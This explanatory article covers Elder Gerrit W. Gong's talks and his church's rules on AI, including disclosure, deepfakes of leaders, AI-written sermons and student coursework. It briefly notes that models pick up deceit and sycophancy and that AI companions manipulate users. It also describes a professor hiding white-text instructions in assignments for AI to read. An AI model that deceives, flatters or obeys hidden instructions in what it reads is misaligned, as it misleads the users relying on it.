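# Elder Gerrit W. Gong on honesty, authenticity and truth in an age of AI

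## Gerrit Gong and his church's 2024 principles for using AI

Gerrit W. Gong is an apostle of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, a Christian church based in Salt Lake City with nearly 18 million members. He has spoken and written about artificial intelligence for church employees, members, university faculty, leaders of other religions and readers interested in foreign policy. Much of this concerns honesty: when to tell people that AI made something, what to do about fake recordings of real people, why students and speakers should do their own work, and how to build AI systems that give true answers. He began with seven principles for the church's own use of AI, which he and a colleague, John C. Pingree, introduced to church employees on 13 March 2024.

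### Gong's background

Gong grew up in Silicon Valley. His father, a professor, co-wrote a physics textbook with William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for inventing the transistor. In *Faith, Ethics, and Human Dignity in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Gong (2025) also recalled that while he worked at the US State Department, Secretary of State George Shultz asked him to help work out what the information age would mean for diplomacy.

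Gerrit W. Gong was at the State Department in 1985 and at the US embassy in Beijing in 1987, according to the church's official biography, *Gerrit W. Gong*. From 1989 he worked at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. He then handled planning and assessment for the president of Brigham Young University (BYU), the church's university in Provo, Utah, until he entered full-time church leadership in 2010. He became an apostle in March 2018, and members call him Elder Gong, using the title for that office.

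Gong has a doctorate in international relations from Oxford and does not present himself as an engineer. In Istanbul in 2025 he thanked "AI-expert friends and colleagues" for their insights. His own questions are closer to a diplomat's, such as who controls the technology and what happens to everyone else when information, capital and power are concentrated among a few people. Deseret News (2026), a church-owned newspaper, describes him as co-chair of the committee that oversees the church's AI working group, so he has helped make some of the rules he explains in public.

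### An apostle's address and written policy

The Quorum of the Twelve Apostles is the church's second-highest governing body, after the First Presidency, which consists of the church's president and two counselors. Latter-day Saints regard all of these men as prophets, so a member would give their advice more weight than a professor's, even on something as ordinary as homework.

That weight has limits. According to the church's commentary *Approaching Latter-day Saint Doctrine*, a single statement by one leader on one occasion "often represents a personal, though well-considered, opinion" and does not bind the whole church. Doctrine comes from the First Presidency and the Twelve deliberating together, and it appears consistently in official publications. Another apostle, D. Todd Christofferson, made the same point in April 2012 at general conference, the church's twice-yearly worldwide meeting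 (reproduced in the B. H. Roberts Foundation's *D. Todd Christofferson teaches that not every statement by a Church leader*). Gong applies the limit to himself, telling the Istanbul audience that he remained "personally responsible for these remarks". In his Rome address, *Faith, Respect, and Moral Compass in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Gong (2025) likewise took responsibility for "personal views and opinions".

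The church keeps most of its written policy in the *General Handbook* (2026), an online book of instructions used by bishops, the unpaid leaders of local congregations. Bishops in different countries work from the same text, with some room to adapt it. The text stays in force until church headquarters revises it, whereas an address is tied to its occasion and audience.

In practice, the line between speeches and written policy is less sharp. The handbook's introduction lists "the words of the living prophets" beside scripture and the handbook itself as places to look for an answer, so an apostle's speech still has some authority where there is no written policy. Speeches also influence policy. In August 2025 Gong told members at BYU that they would not grow spiritually if AI wrote their talks for worship services. That was counsel, and bishops had no written rule on the point to apply. Four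 months later the church added guidance on AI to the handbook. *Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which announced the change, cited speeches by Gong and his fellow apostle David A. Bednar as earlier teaching of the same principles.

Gong presented the March 2024 principles in a speech. Church News' *New AI-powered search assistant added to General Handbook* (2025) reports that he told employees the First Presidency and the Twelve had approved them. They are therefore the institution's promises about its own conduct rather than one man's opinion. Pingree, who directed the department that reviews church materials, said that the principles were there "to support the responsible use of AI by the Church workforce" and added that members might find them helpful too. Quoting them as a rule for what members may do with ChatGPT at home goes beyond that purpose.

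### The seven principles

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2024) published the principles along with an account of the presentation. Gong asked employees to be "neither giddy nor alarmist" about generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request. The church expected to use it in family history research, in translation, and in answering members' questions from approved sources. He cautioned employees not to flood members with material simply because AI had made it quick to produce, and to remember that the church exists primarily as a source of God's truth and only secondarily as a supplier of information.

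The seven principles come under four heads:

- Spiritual connection: AI should support the connection between God and people and never take its place. The church will use AI in positive and uplifting ways that keep to its standards, honesty and integrity among them.
- Transparency: people will know when they are dealing with AI, and the church will attribute AI-made content where it might otherwise mislead.
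- Privacy and security: the church will protect sacred and personal information when it uses AI.
- Accountability: the church will obey the law and its own policies. It will also move deliberately, testing and reviewing what AI produces for accuracy and truthfulness.

The church's standing page, *Principles for Church Use of Artificial Intelligence*, begins with a short statement of its religious premise, that God is the source of all truth and that AI can help people search the sources God has appointed but cannot replace them.

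Most of the principles are general, as such documents usually are. The church promised regular testing but gave no schedule or pass mark, and it did not commit to publishing the results. The transparency principles are more specific, and readers can check the church's conduct against them.

### When the church has to disclose AI

The church promises, without exception, that people who interact with it "will understand when they are interfacing with artificial intelligence", even if the answers are good and no one would object. This commits the church to making sure people understand, so a notice buried in the terms of use would not be enough if the user still believed a human was replying.

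The church had a real case within about a year, when it added a search assistant to the online *General Handbook* in March 2025. A bishop who wants to know who may take part in a baptism can type the question, and the software finds passages that seem relevant, writes a summary and links to the sections it drew on. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) described the answers as "ChatGPT-style". According to Church News, the church announced the tool as AI-powered and told users to verify its responses through the links, so the bishop knows he is using AI. If the same software answered through a chat window with a first name and a photograph of a friendly volunteer, the church would be breaking its promise even if every answer were correct.

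Knowing that a machine wrote the summary also protects the bishop from mistaking it for the handbook's own wording and giving it an authority that nobody conferred. The First Presidency and the Twelve oversee the handbook's text, but not each sentence that the assistant composes from it.

The church has promised to attribute finished content created with AI, such as articles, images and recordings, when people could misunderstand its "authenticity, accuracy, or authorship" or when the content could mislead them on those points. It has not promised to do so in other cases.

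On a natural reading of the principle, the church does not have to label an AI-drafted translation that people have checked and approved. For example, a named writer might write a magazine article in English. Software then drafts a Portuguese version, a translator checks it line by line against the English and corrects it, and an editor approves the result. A reader in Brazil will believe that the named writer wrote the article, that the Portuguese matches the English, and that the church stands behind it. These beliefs are all true, even though AI wrote the first version of every Portuguese sentence.

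Small changes to the facts would alter the answer. If nobody checked the draft, readers would trust the wording more than it deserved, and the church would owe them attribution on grounds of accuracy. If AI had also composed the English and the named writer had merely approved it, the byline would mislead readers about authorship. Add an audio version in a synthetic copy of the writer's voice, and listeners could take it for a real recording, which is a problem of authenticity. (Gong later said that the church would not clone its leaders' voices at all.)

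The church promises to disclose its use of AI only when readers could be misled, and readers never see how someone inside the church makes that judgment. When they find no label, they cannot tell whether AI wasn't used or an editor judged its use harmless. Disclosing every use would remove the doubt, but a corrected spelling and an invented photograph would carry the same notice, and people would soon stop reading the notices. For a large publisher, the conditional promise is probably the better choice, provided that staff consider what an ordinary reader will assume as well as what they themselves intended. The principles don't require staff to do this. They also leave open whether attribution means naming the tool, describing how much it did, or only stating that AI helped.

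Other church bodies have taken up the idea. The AI policy for faculty, staff and students at BYU–Hawaii, a sister university of BYU in Provo, requires attribution.

### Honesty, authenticity and truth

In the same March 2024 presentation, Gong set a standard that goes beyond the written principles. He told employees that the Holy Ghost should be able to confirm the "truth and authenticity" of whatever the church publishes. He repeated the line at BYU in August 2025, as Church News' *At BYU Education Week, Elder Gong shares the most important thing* (2025) reports, and the church quoted it again when it announced the handbook guidance. The standard is a demanding one for Latter-day Saints, who believe that God gives people truth and guidance, usually through the Holy Ghost, which they call revelation. It also requires both truth and authenticity, and material made with AI can have one without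 the other.

Honesty concerns how a person behaves. An honest person does not mislead others, including about who or what made something. Authenticity concerns where a thing comes from. A letter or recording is authentic if it comes from its apparent source. Truth is a property of assertions, and Gong uses the word both for ordinary facts, which anyone can check, and for what God reveals.

One of Gong's own stories shows that AI text can be false even when nobody is dishonest and everyone knows where it came from. In a note to the Rome address, he recalls that his family tried out ChatGPT when it first appeared by asking it for a journal entry about their reunion. The program produced a pleasant account of a lodge and its skilled chefs. Gong called it "Impressive—but not true," since Gong reunions have neither. AI researchers call this kind of error hallucination, in which a model presents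 a false statement as fact.

A person can be dishonest without saying anything false. A student who hands in an accurate essay that AI wrote misleads the teacher about who did the work. A forged recording of an apostle reading a real Bible verse is inauthentic, even if the listener accepts every word of the verse. A member who forwards that recording in good faith is being honest but still spreads a fake.

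One of Gong's best-known lines depends on the difference between the two senses of truth. In the church's account of the March 2024 presentation, he said that generative AI "can never replace revelation or generate truth". LDS Living, a magazine for church members, printed the sentence with "from God" at the end. The shorter version is wrong, because software that gives the correct date of a battle has generated a true statement, and the handbook assistant would be useless if it could not generate true statements. When "from God" is included, Gong is making a religious claim about where revelation comes from, which no test of factual accuracy could support or refute. His 2025 addresses use the longer version, so it is the fairer guide to what he means.

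His tradition has a reason for connecting these ideas. *Oh Say What Is Truth*, an article on truth in Latter-day Saint thought, quotes a philosopher of the faith who traces the word "truth" to "troth", a pledge of faithfulness made "uprightly and without deceit". On that view, truth is partly a way of living and includes honesty. According to the article, church members also often consider revelation the surest source of truth.

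An employee publishing a draft has to check authenticity and truthfulness separately, because a label showing where an article came from doesn't correct its errors, and a fact-checker can confirm every line of an article with a false byline. Neither method can verify revealed truth, which Latter-day Saints confirm through prayer and outsiders have no agreed way to check. The 2024 principles reflect these distinctions, intentionally or not, by mentioning honesty under spiritual connection, authenticity under transparency, and truthfulness under accountability.

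### Gong's addresses on AI, 2024 to 2026

Gong adjusts his argument to his audience. He can appeal directly to the Holy Ghost when speaking to Latter-day Saints, but in Istanbul and Rome he relied more on human dignity and the common good.

- 13 March 2024: presentation of the principles, with Pingree, to church employees worldwide.
- 29 July 2025: Religions for Peace World Council, Istanbul, to leaders of many faiths.
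- 19 August 2025: BYU Education Week, Provo, to an audience of thousands, largely church members.
- 21 October 2025: Rome Summit on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence, to religious leaders and policy experts, at a venue in Vatican City, according to Church News' *AI needs 'moral grounding and moral compass,' Elder Gong says* (2025).
- 5 November 2025: Organized Intelligence, Salt Lake City, which Deseret News (2025) described as a conference on Latter-day Saint perspectives on AI, to its participants.
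- 26 May 2026: Athens Summit on AI Ethics, to leaders from several religious traditions.
- 7 June 2026: a video workshop for church members, which Deseret News (2026) covered.
- 24 August 2026: BYU University Conference, to professors and other faculty, as reported in the Daily Herald's *'We can embrace this opportunity'* (2026).
- 17 September 2026: an essay for foreign-policy readers in the magazine *Diplomatic Courier*, Gong's *AI is not value–neutral* (2026).

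## The 2025 warnings about deepfakes and the loss of trust

Between July and October 2025, Gong spoke about deception to audiences in Istanbul, Provo and Rome. In Istanbul he only raised the problem. He made his fullest argument three weeks later at BYU Education Week, and he repeated it in Rome with a longer list of things AI can counterfeit.

### Counterfeits in Istanbul and Rome

One of the "profound questions" Gong listed in Istanbul was "who and what will define perceptual 'truth'". He seems to have meant what people take to be true once software has selected, summarized or invented much of what they see. He gave no direct answer, but later in the address he objected to leaving AI's moral compass to "the small group developing the technology". This worry extends beyond deepfakes, because a chatbot that gives slightly slanted answers to hundreds of millions of people could shift their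 beliefs more than a forged video could.

In an endnote he discussed AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. He wrote that the release of "adult" versions showed how manipulative and addictive AI can be "in counterfeiting human intimacy". Users usually know that a companion is software, so a notice saying so would satisfy the church's 2024 principle on transparency but change very little. The appearance of affection can still mislead them.

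In Rome, Gong called talking to a chatbot "soliloquy masquerading as dialogue". His point is that the person is still alone, even if the comfort is real, as some lonely users would say. He also warned against treating AI as a person and against letting it become a counterfeit source of divine inspiration.

### The argument at BYU

Gong began the BYU address, "An Ear to Wisdom, a Heart to Understanding", with a joke. According to Deseret News (2025), some smiling young people had once asked whether he was the real Elder Gong or "the artificial AI Elder Gong", and he told them he was the real one.

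Elder Gong warned that deepfakes deceive people, and that people who learn some recordings are fake may stop believing any of them. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2025) quotes him as saying that the church was establishing protocols to guard against deepfakes, to "call out intentional misuse of AI", and to lessen the tendency to "disbelieve everything when we can't trust some things".

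These aims can conflict. If the church told members to suspect every video, fewer would fall for fakes, but more would dismiss genuine recordings. It therefore needs a way to confirm genuine recordings as well as a way to warn about fakes. Calling out a particular forgery is better than a general warning because it casts no doubt on other recordings. But the church would have to do this consistently, because if it denounced only some fakes, members could take its silence about the others as confirmation that they were real.

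After speaking about forgers, Gong held his listeners to the same standard of truth and authenticity "in our form and in our content" that he had set for church employees in 2024. Most of the listeners were ordinary members, who give talks, teach classes and forward videos to their relatives.

He didn't define form and content. On a natural reading, content is what someone communicates, and form is the voice, picture or layout that carries it. For example, a Sunday school teacher might show a video about nineteenth-century pioneers with accurate narration but AI-made "photographs" that the class takes for archive pictures. The content is true but the form is misleading, which a caption would probably fix. If a speaker reads out an invented quotation in his own voice, the content is false, and a caption about AI wouldn't correct it.

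In Rome, Gong told religious leaders and policy experts that his church, like others, "is creating protocols", so the work was evidently unfinished. He also described the second harm more cautiously, as a concern that "some people" would disbelieve everything, whereas at BYU he had spoken of a tendency for people to do so.

### Why AI cannot generate truth from God

In Istanbul, Gong had said that AI "cannot provide inspired divine truth or independent moral guidance". At BYU, he said it cannot "generate truth from God". He repeated the point in Rome and in November, when Deseret News reported it. In a 2026 video described by The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2026), he said that AI can organize information but cannot offer "divine truth".

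Gong gave the religious grounds in Rome. The Doctrine and Covenants, a book of Latter-day Saint scripture, equates intelligence with "light and truth" and says it "was not created or made". Because people make AI, it is not intelligence in the scriptural sense, however well it reasons. Gong applied this limit even to a future superintelligence, because in his view reasoning and knowledge do not fully define human beings, let alone God.

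The verb "generate" matters in Gong's claim because AI could pass on truth from God without being its source. When software quotes a Bible verse or translates a sermon, a believer may still hold that the message came from God. The claim also allows for a reader to feel the Holy Ghost confirm a passage that software helped to translate. Gong told the BYU audience that AI may help with research, editing and translation, which suggests he does not think its involvement necessarily spoils the result.

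In Rome too, Gong distinguished revelation from ordinary accuracy. He proposed an evaluation that would require AI models to have expert knowledge of the dates, names and history of religions, but he denied that AI was "a source or arbiter of truth".

The companion claim about "independent moral guidance" is easier for an outsider to dispute. Gong supported it in Istanbul by saying that an AI's moral principles are "only those its creators consciously inject and align". As a factual claim about how AI is developed, this is too strong. Models also pick up tendencies that nobody intended, and Gong mentioned deceit and sycophancy among them in Rome.

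Lincoln Cannon (2025), in *God, Humanity, and Artificial Intelligence*, called the Istanbul address perhaps the most important speech on AI by a leader of the church. Cannon is a Latter-day Saint who writes in favor of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. He accepts Gong's warning against idolatry and agrees that AI "is not our God". But he objects to the word "tool" for anything that could have a moral compass, as Gong wants AI to have, and prefers to compare AI to a child. Latter-day Saint scripture describes people gaining agency and receiving truth and light gradually, and Cannon suggests that AI might also gain moral agency, with human help.

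Cannon's argument bears on Gong's line about divine truth, though Cannon does not discuss it. If a machine could grow into a moral agent, it might one day receive truth from God as a person does, and Gong's limit would then apply only to today's AI. Gong treats the limit as permanent. They disagree about whether something people make can become the kind of being God speaks to, and improvements in chatbots won't resolve that disagreement.

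### How well people spot fakes

The evidence for the first half of Gong's warning is strong. *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes*, by Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024), pooled 56 papers in which a total of 86,155 participants tried to tell AI-made material from the real thing. They were right 55.5% of the time on average, and the margin of error included the 50% expected from guessing. Average accuracy was 57% for video, 53% for images and 62% for audio, though the audio figure rests on few studies. Training and other aids raised accuracy to only about 65%.

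Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid (2025) tested how well people detect cloned voices in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*. Listeners judged a cloned voice to be the same person as the real speaker about 80% of the time, and correctly identified AI voices as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. A member who has listened to an apostle for years might do better than these listeners, but he might also hear the familiar voice and stop listening critically.

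Laboratory tests can make people seem better or worse at spotting fakes than they are in ordinary life. Participants know that some of the material is fake, so they are on their guard. But they usually can't see who posted a clip or check whether anyone else has reported it. AI-made voices and video have also improved since these studies, so people today probably do worse on the newest fakes.

In March 2024, Gong recommended three defenses: the Holy Ghost, wisdom and trusted sources (The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, 2024). He said people should "seek to discern before believing" if something "does not feel right" or conflicts with what they know is true. These experiments did not test spiritual discernment, and it is hard to see how an experiment could. As everyday advice, though, checking for conflict only catches fakes that contradict what the listener already believes.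 A forged clip of an apostle announcing shorter Sunday meetings would contradict no doctrine, and the church did announce shorter meetings in 2018. A member who relied on what felt right could have accepted a forgery or doubted the real announcement. Checking the church's website would have given the right answer in either case.

### Whether fakes discredit real recordings

The second half of the warning has weaker support. If people stop believing recordings, someone caught on a real one can claim it is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend.

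*The Liar's Dividend* (Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, 2025) tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing true stories as misinformation, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw stories about real political scandals, followed by responses that the researchers had written for the politicians. Falsely calling a story misinformation raised support for the politician more than apologizing or staying silent did. The tactic worked against written reports but largely failed against video. It did not lower people's general trust in the media.

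So politicians can gain by dismissing real evidence as fake, as Gong's argument would predict. But these participants did not come to disbelieve everything, and most still believed video. That may not last. The surveys took place before convincing AI video was common, and viewers may have trusted video because they thought it was hard to fake.

Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) found an effect closer to the one Gong fears. For *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, they showed a deepfake of Barack Obama to 2,005 people in Britain. It was more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to mislead them, and the uncertain viewers then had less trust in news on social media. This fits Gong's milder wording in Rome, but it is a narrower loss of trust than the one he described at BYU. Slightly lower trust in social media may also just reflect what viewers learned from seeing a deepfake.

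Sceptics think institutions can contain much of the damage. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, grants that deepfakes have become easier to make and harder to tell from genuine recordings, but he looks to institutional safeguards rather than digital ones. The idea is that people seldom judge a recording by its appearance alone, but also consider who published it and what that publisher would lose if it turned out to be false. A newspaper with a reputation to protect can vouch for a video even when nobody can tell by looking whether it is real.

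Gong's advice to rely on trusted sources is the same remedy, and it suits a centralized church. If a clip shows an apostle changing a policy, church headquarters can say within hours whether he did. The remedy works less well for a recording that embarrasses the church. Headquarters would have a reason to call it fake, so a denial would prove little without witnesses, the original file or an independent examination. In 2024 Gong named the Holy Ghost, scripture, the words of the prophets and the church's website as trusted sources, none of which is an outside check on the church.

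### Fakes of church leaders and the missing protocols

Gong explained in 2024 that church leaders make good targets for deepfakes because their faces and voices are well known, hours of recordings are public, and they have motivated opponents. But the documented fakes of Latter-day Saint leaders are demonstrations that leaders themselves used for teaching. In 2019, the senior church leader Jack N. Gerard showed BYU–Idaho students a deepfake of the university's president (*How to avoid 'deepfakes' and deception, according to a General Authority*, Church News, 2019).

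Gong apparently did the same with his own voice at the March 2024 presentation to employees. *AI in the Church* (2024), a blog post, reproduces an attendee's account that Gong played an audio deepfake trained on his talks, which the attendee found "freaky accurate". *The Church on Artificial Intelligence* (Cannon, 2024) attributes the story to Matthew Watkins, a church employee who attended. The church's published account doesn't mention the demonstration.

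Neither church announcements nor press coverage appears to document a hostile AI imitation of an apostle that reached a large audience, though some with smaller audiences may well exist.

The Catholic Church has had a much harder time with deepfakes. About a month after Pope Leo XIV took office, AFP's *TikTok, YouTube rack up views of AI-generated Pope sermons* (2025) identified dozens of pages posting hundreds of fabricated sermons and speeches in English and Spanish that were attributed to him. AFP found that one Spanish-language video had 9.6 million views on TikTok and another had 32.9 million. The second fooled viewers despite its AI label. DW's *Fact check* (2025) describes a fake sermon in which the pope praises Burkina Faso's military ruler. The Vatican's news portal warned the public about such messages.

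View counts don't measure how many people were deceived, and an apostle is far less famous than a pope. The labeled video still matters for Gong's church because a label may not be enough to keep the church's 2024 promise that people would understand when they were dealing with AI.

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints said in March 2024 that it would address deceitful content through official channels "as needed". It does not appear to have published the protocols that Gong mentioned at BYU and in Rome. The guidance it added to its handbook in December 2025 has four principles, covering uplifting use, preparation of talks and blessings, advice on sensitive matters, and confidential data. None deals with deepfakes or impersonation. The church's decision not to clone its leaders' voices applies to its own staff and does not prevent forgeries by others.

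Since autumn 2025 the church has posted videos on a separate YouTube channel for each apostle. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *Church Publishes YouTube Channels for Apostles* lists the channels. The church did not present them as a defense against fakes, but they may help a member who doubts a clip and looks for it there. Finding the clip would confirm that it is real, but a real clip could be missing because an apostle may speak at events that his channel doesn't carry.

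The church may have protocols that it keeps private, and it has good reason not to tell forgers how it detects fakes. Members would still need to know where to send a suspicious recording and where the church will post its answer.

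## Rules for talks, images, voices and student work, November 2025 to August 2026

In November 2025, on the last day of the Organized Intelligence conference in Salt Lake City, Gong announced some of the working rules that church headquarters had developed since the 2024 principles. Deseret News (2025) dates the speech to Wednesday 5 November, and the fifth was a Wednesday that year. *Elder Gerrit W. Gong*, Richardson's summary for an interfaith blog, gives 6 November, as does the dateline of the TechBuzz News (2025) report.

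### The November 2025 rules

- General conference talks: the church asks speakers not to have AI write either a first draft or the final text.
- Images of deity: the church does not use AI-generated images of Heavenly Father (God the Father) or Jesus Christ.
- Leaders' voices: the church will not clone them.
- Other AI images and voices: the church generally avoids them. Staff can request an exception, and the church will always label the result.
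- Wording about AI: the church will try to avoid language suggesting that AI has emotions, judgment, moral agency, spiritual capacity or divine authority.

Gong gave his fullest reason for the request about conference talks. He said that people at general conference should be able to trust that every message is divinely inspired, and that AI cannot replace inspiration or "the individual work that invites it". As worded, the request covers only drafts, so a speaker could still use AI to find a verse or check a date.

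He wanted careful wording so that people would understand AI's limits. For example, a bishop who read on a help page that the handbook assistant "understands your concerns" might start treating a search tool as a counselor.

Gong's reported remarks include no separate reason for the rules on images of deity and leaders' voices. His statement in the same speech that "Deity is never artificial at any time, in any way" probably explains the rule on images. The objection is probably to the maker, since a painter, unlike software, can work from faith. It can't be that an AI picture of Christ is imaginary, because every painting of Christ in the church's buildings is too. Whatever its reason, the rule on voices has a practical benefit, because a member who learns that a recording of an apostle is synthetic knows at once that the church didn't issue it.

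These rules apply to the church's own output and to the few people who speak at general conference. "We ask" is phrased as a request, though conference speakers are very unlikely to ignore it. Gong set no rule for ordinary members, but he repeated his August advice against letting AI write sacrament meeting talks, the short addresses members give at weekly worship. He gave the same advice about homework for seminary, the church's religion classes for teenagers.

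Members therefore remain free to do things with AI that church headquarters won't. The Salt Lake Tribune's *LDS cinema enters a new era as members turn to A.I* (August 2026) described videos that members had made entirely with AI, telling stories from the Book of Mormon, the church's best-known scripture. Viewers praised a trailer for one such film, but scholars had misgivings. A member who used AI to generate the scene in which Christ appears in the Book of Mormon would not be breaking the church's rule on images.

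### Labeling every AI image and voice

The church's 2024 transparency principle requires it to attribute AI-made content only where people might otherwise be misled. The November 2025 rule removes that condition for images and voices. For example, an AI-made wheat field behind a quotation in a lesson manual would mislead nobody, so the 2024 principle would not require a label. The 2025 rule would require one, as it would for a synthetic narrator reading a magazine article aloud.

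This is better for readers. Staff no longer have to guess what an audience will assume, and if they follow the rule, any picture without a label was not generated by AI. The church seldom uses AI images, so labels should also stay rare enough for people to notice.

Text still falls under the conditional principle, so an unlabeled article may contain sentences that AI drafted. Treating text differently makes some sense, because people take a photograph or a recording as evidence that something happened but rarely read an article's phrasing that way.

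The rule depends on the term "AI-generated", which Gong did not define in his reported remarks. A phone may use AI to sharpen faces, and a designer may use it to remove a power line from a photograph of a temple. Church staff will need to decide how much alteration requires a label.

### What the General Handbook added

Members got written guidance on 16 December 2025, in section 38.8.47 of the *General Handbook*. LDS365, a website that follows church news, reprints the section in full. The section's first rule is that members should not use AI to create or spread anything "false, misleading, illegal, or harmful", and that they should check AI output for accuracy.

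That rule applies more broadly than the four principles later in the section. A member who made a deepfake of an apostle would break it. It is less clear whether someone who believed the clip and forwarded it would also break it, because that person would not have used AI.

According to the section, AI "cannot replace the individual work and spiritual guidance required" for talks, but it can help with "research, editing, translation, and similar tasks". This is firm counsel, but it is not a ban that a bishop could easily enforce. The section does not tell him to ask speakers how they prepared or require speakers to tell the congregation that they used AI.

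Two weeks later, the blog Wheat & Tares complained in *The Church's New AI Policy* (2025) that the section's part on learning and teaching gives an ordinary member little direction on writing a talk. That is fair about that part, which mostly describes how Jesus taught, but the section lists acceptable tasks further down, under church assignments. The blog also objected that the church asks members to avoid misleading communication without pledging the same candor itself. The church had made such a pledge about AI in 2024, but it doesn't cover the rest of the church's communication, where the criticism has more force.

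### Preparing one talk with AI

Suppose a bishop asks a Brazilian woman in Utah to speak for ten minutes on forgiveness, and she starts by asking a chatbot for relevant scriptures and conference addresses. The handbook allows this as research, and Richardson reports that Gong accepted it too. She should look up every quotation, because chatbots sometimes invent them.

Next she has the software translate a paragraph of her grandmother's letter from Portuguese, which is also acceptable, and she can check the result herself. She writes the talk in English and asks for help with the grammar and length. That counts as editing, but a chatbot asked to "improve" a page may rewrite nearly every sentence, and the guidance doesn't say how much rewriting is too much.

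She dislikes the result, so she tells the chatbot to write a new talk from her notes, and she reads it out on Sunday. Gong objects to this last step.

Gong's objection in 2025 was about spiritual growth, and he did not accuse anyone of deceiving a congregation. His fellow apostle David A. Bednar has made a similar argument. In a passage quoted in BYU Speeches' *The Aims and AI*, he grants that AI can produce "fabulous content" but says the purpose is "working and becoming what God intends".

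By 2026 Gong was also making an argument about honesty. KSL, a church-owned broadcaster, quotes him in *BYU professor says AI can strengthen faith* asking people not to "claim as your own work what you know AI has primarily done". A congregation normally assumes that a speaker wrote her own talk, so reading out one that a chatbot wrote, without saying so, would mislead them.

Both objections therefore apply to her, but either could apply alone. If she began by saying that ChatGPT had written the talk, she would deceive nobody but would still have skipped the work. If she had studied and prayed for three weeks and then let the software choose the words, she might have grown a good deal while taking credit for phrasing that wasn't hers. The guidance on talks is based mainly on the speaker's growth, and disclosing the use of AI doesn't make up for skipping the work that produces it.

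An AI draft may not always prevent growth. Alex Kirry, a radio host and father of seven, told KSL that he worries his children will get nothing out of preparing a lesson with AI, but he also pointed out that they stand up in front of a class far more often than he did at their age. Without an AI draft, a shy teenager or a convert still learning the language may decline when the bishop asks them to speak.

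### Help from human writers

People had help with their words long before chatbots. Politicians employ speechwriters, editors rework paragraphs, and many parents have written a small child's talk. If that help is acceptable, it is fair to ask why the same help from software should be worse.

By Gong's argument about growth, a man whose wife writes his talk has skipped the same work as a man who has ChatGPT write it. BYU–Hawaii applies this reasoning to coursework, forbidding any use of AI that would count as plagiarism or cheating "if the AI tool were a person or source". If a student may ask a roommate to check her spelling, she may also ask a chatbot, unless her professor has ruled out AI. She may not take a whole essay from either.

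Honesty depends more on what the audience expects. Most people know that presidents have speechwriters, so a president who uses one misleads few listeners. A neighbor speaking in church would be more likely to mislead, because the congregation doesn't expect a speechwriter.

The request to conference speakers mentions only AI, but if a speaker's own work invites inspiration, using a human ghostwriter is a problem too. A believer could answer that God can inspire a human helper but not a machine. That is a real difference within Latter-day Saint belief, but the speaker still would not have done the work. The comparison does not refute Gong's reasoning, but it suggests that he should apply it to human help as well.

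### Student work at BYU

Gong discussed student work most fully in "Becoming BYU in an Age of Artificial Intelligence", an address to BYU faculty on 24 August 2026. According to the Daily Herald, he said it was hard to "completely ban AI from our classrooms" and still expect students to learn to use it. He also doubted that AI would soon bring a life of leisure.

He warned that AI should not replace students' own work or encourage laziness, dependence or dishonesty. Students can become lazy or dependent without misleading anyone. For example, a student whose professor allows AI on every assignment could report each use truthfully and still finish the course unable to write a paragraph alone.

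Gong advised professors to try the technology themselves and to have an AI policy for each class, which might be "as direct as 'Do your own work.'" Four months earlier, Justin Collings, BYU's academic vice president, had asked for more detailed policies in an address to an all-faculty meeting on 27 April 2026, published by BYU Speeches. He said professors could decide their own AI policies but should state them clearly for every class. The syllabus must name the permitted uses and each assignment must define them, so that students never have to wonder whether they are cheating. Students should be open about how they use AI. Collings compared AI used well to a spotter at the gym, who stands ready to help but doesn't lift the weights.

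Gong's sentence "Do your own work" would not meet Collings's standard by itself. A student might have a chatbot explain a theory, suggest an outline and fix her commas, and sincerely believe that the essay is her own, while her professor thinks the outline was half the assignment. Professors could open with it, but they would also need to list which uses of AI they allow.

They also need a rule for when a syllabus doesn't mention AI. BYU–Hawaii's rule is that students may not use generative AI for assignments unless the professor has addressed it. Collings gave no default for Provo, so students there don't know whether they may use AI if their professor forgets to write a policy.

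Enforcement is harder. Tyler Griffin, an associate dean of religious education at BYU, told KSL that he used to hide instructions in his assignments in white text that AI would read but students wouldn't see. This worked, but he stopped because he felt like a policeman waiting by the road. Now he tells students what they stand to lose, and compares using AI to having someone else eat their Thanksgiving dinner. This approach probably suits a religion class, but it does little for honest students in a course with competitive grades whose classmates still use AI.

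Another approach is to design the software so that students have to work first. At the November 2025 conference, Kim B. Clark, a former head of the church's education system, proposed an AI tutor for its students. The tutor would give feedback only after they had done the reading and written the essays themselves, Deseret News reports.

### The cost of admitting AI use

In 13 experiments for *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted someone less after learning that he or she had used AI. In one case, students' trust in a professor fell by about 16% when the professor disclosed using AI for grading. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it mandatory removed the effect. But people lost even more trust if they kept quiet and someone else exposed them.

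Labeling content has a similar drawback. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested news headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate, even when the headlines were true. Labeling a headline false lowered its rating about three times as much.

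So a member who tells the congregation that AI helped her find two quotations may lose more trust than a neighbor who had AI write his whole talk and said nothing. This gives people a reason to stay silent, though it doesn't make silence honest. Schilke and Reimann trace the loss of trust to a sense that using AI is not quite legitimate. If they are right, clear lists of permitted uses, like the handbook's and the ones Collings wants, could reduce that loss by showing that the speaker or student did nothing wrong. None of these experiments took place in a congregation, where people know the speaker and may be more forgiving.

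### What members consider appropriate

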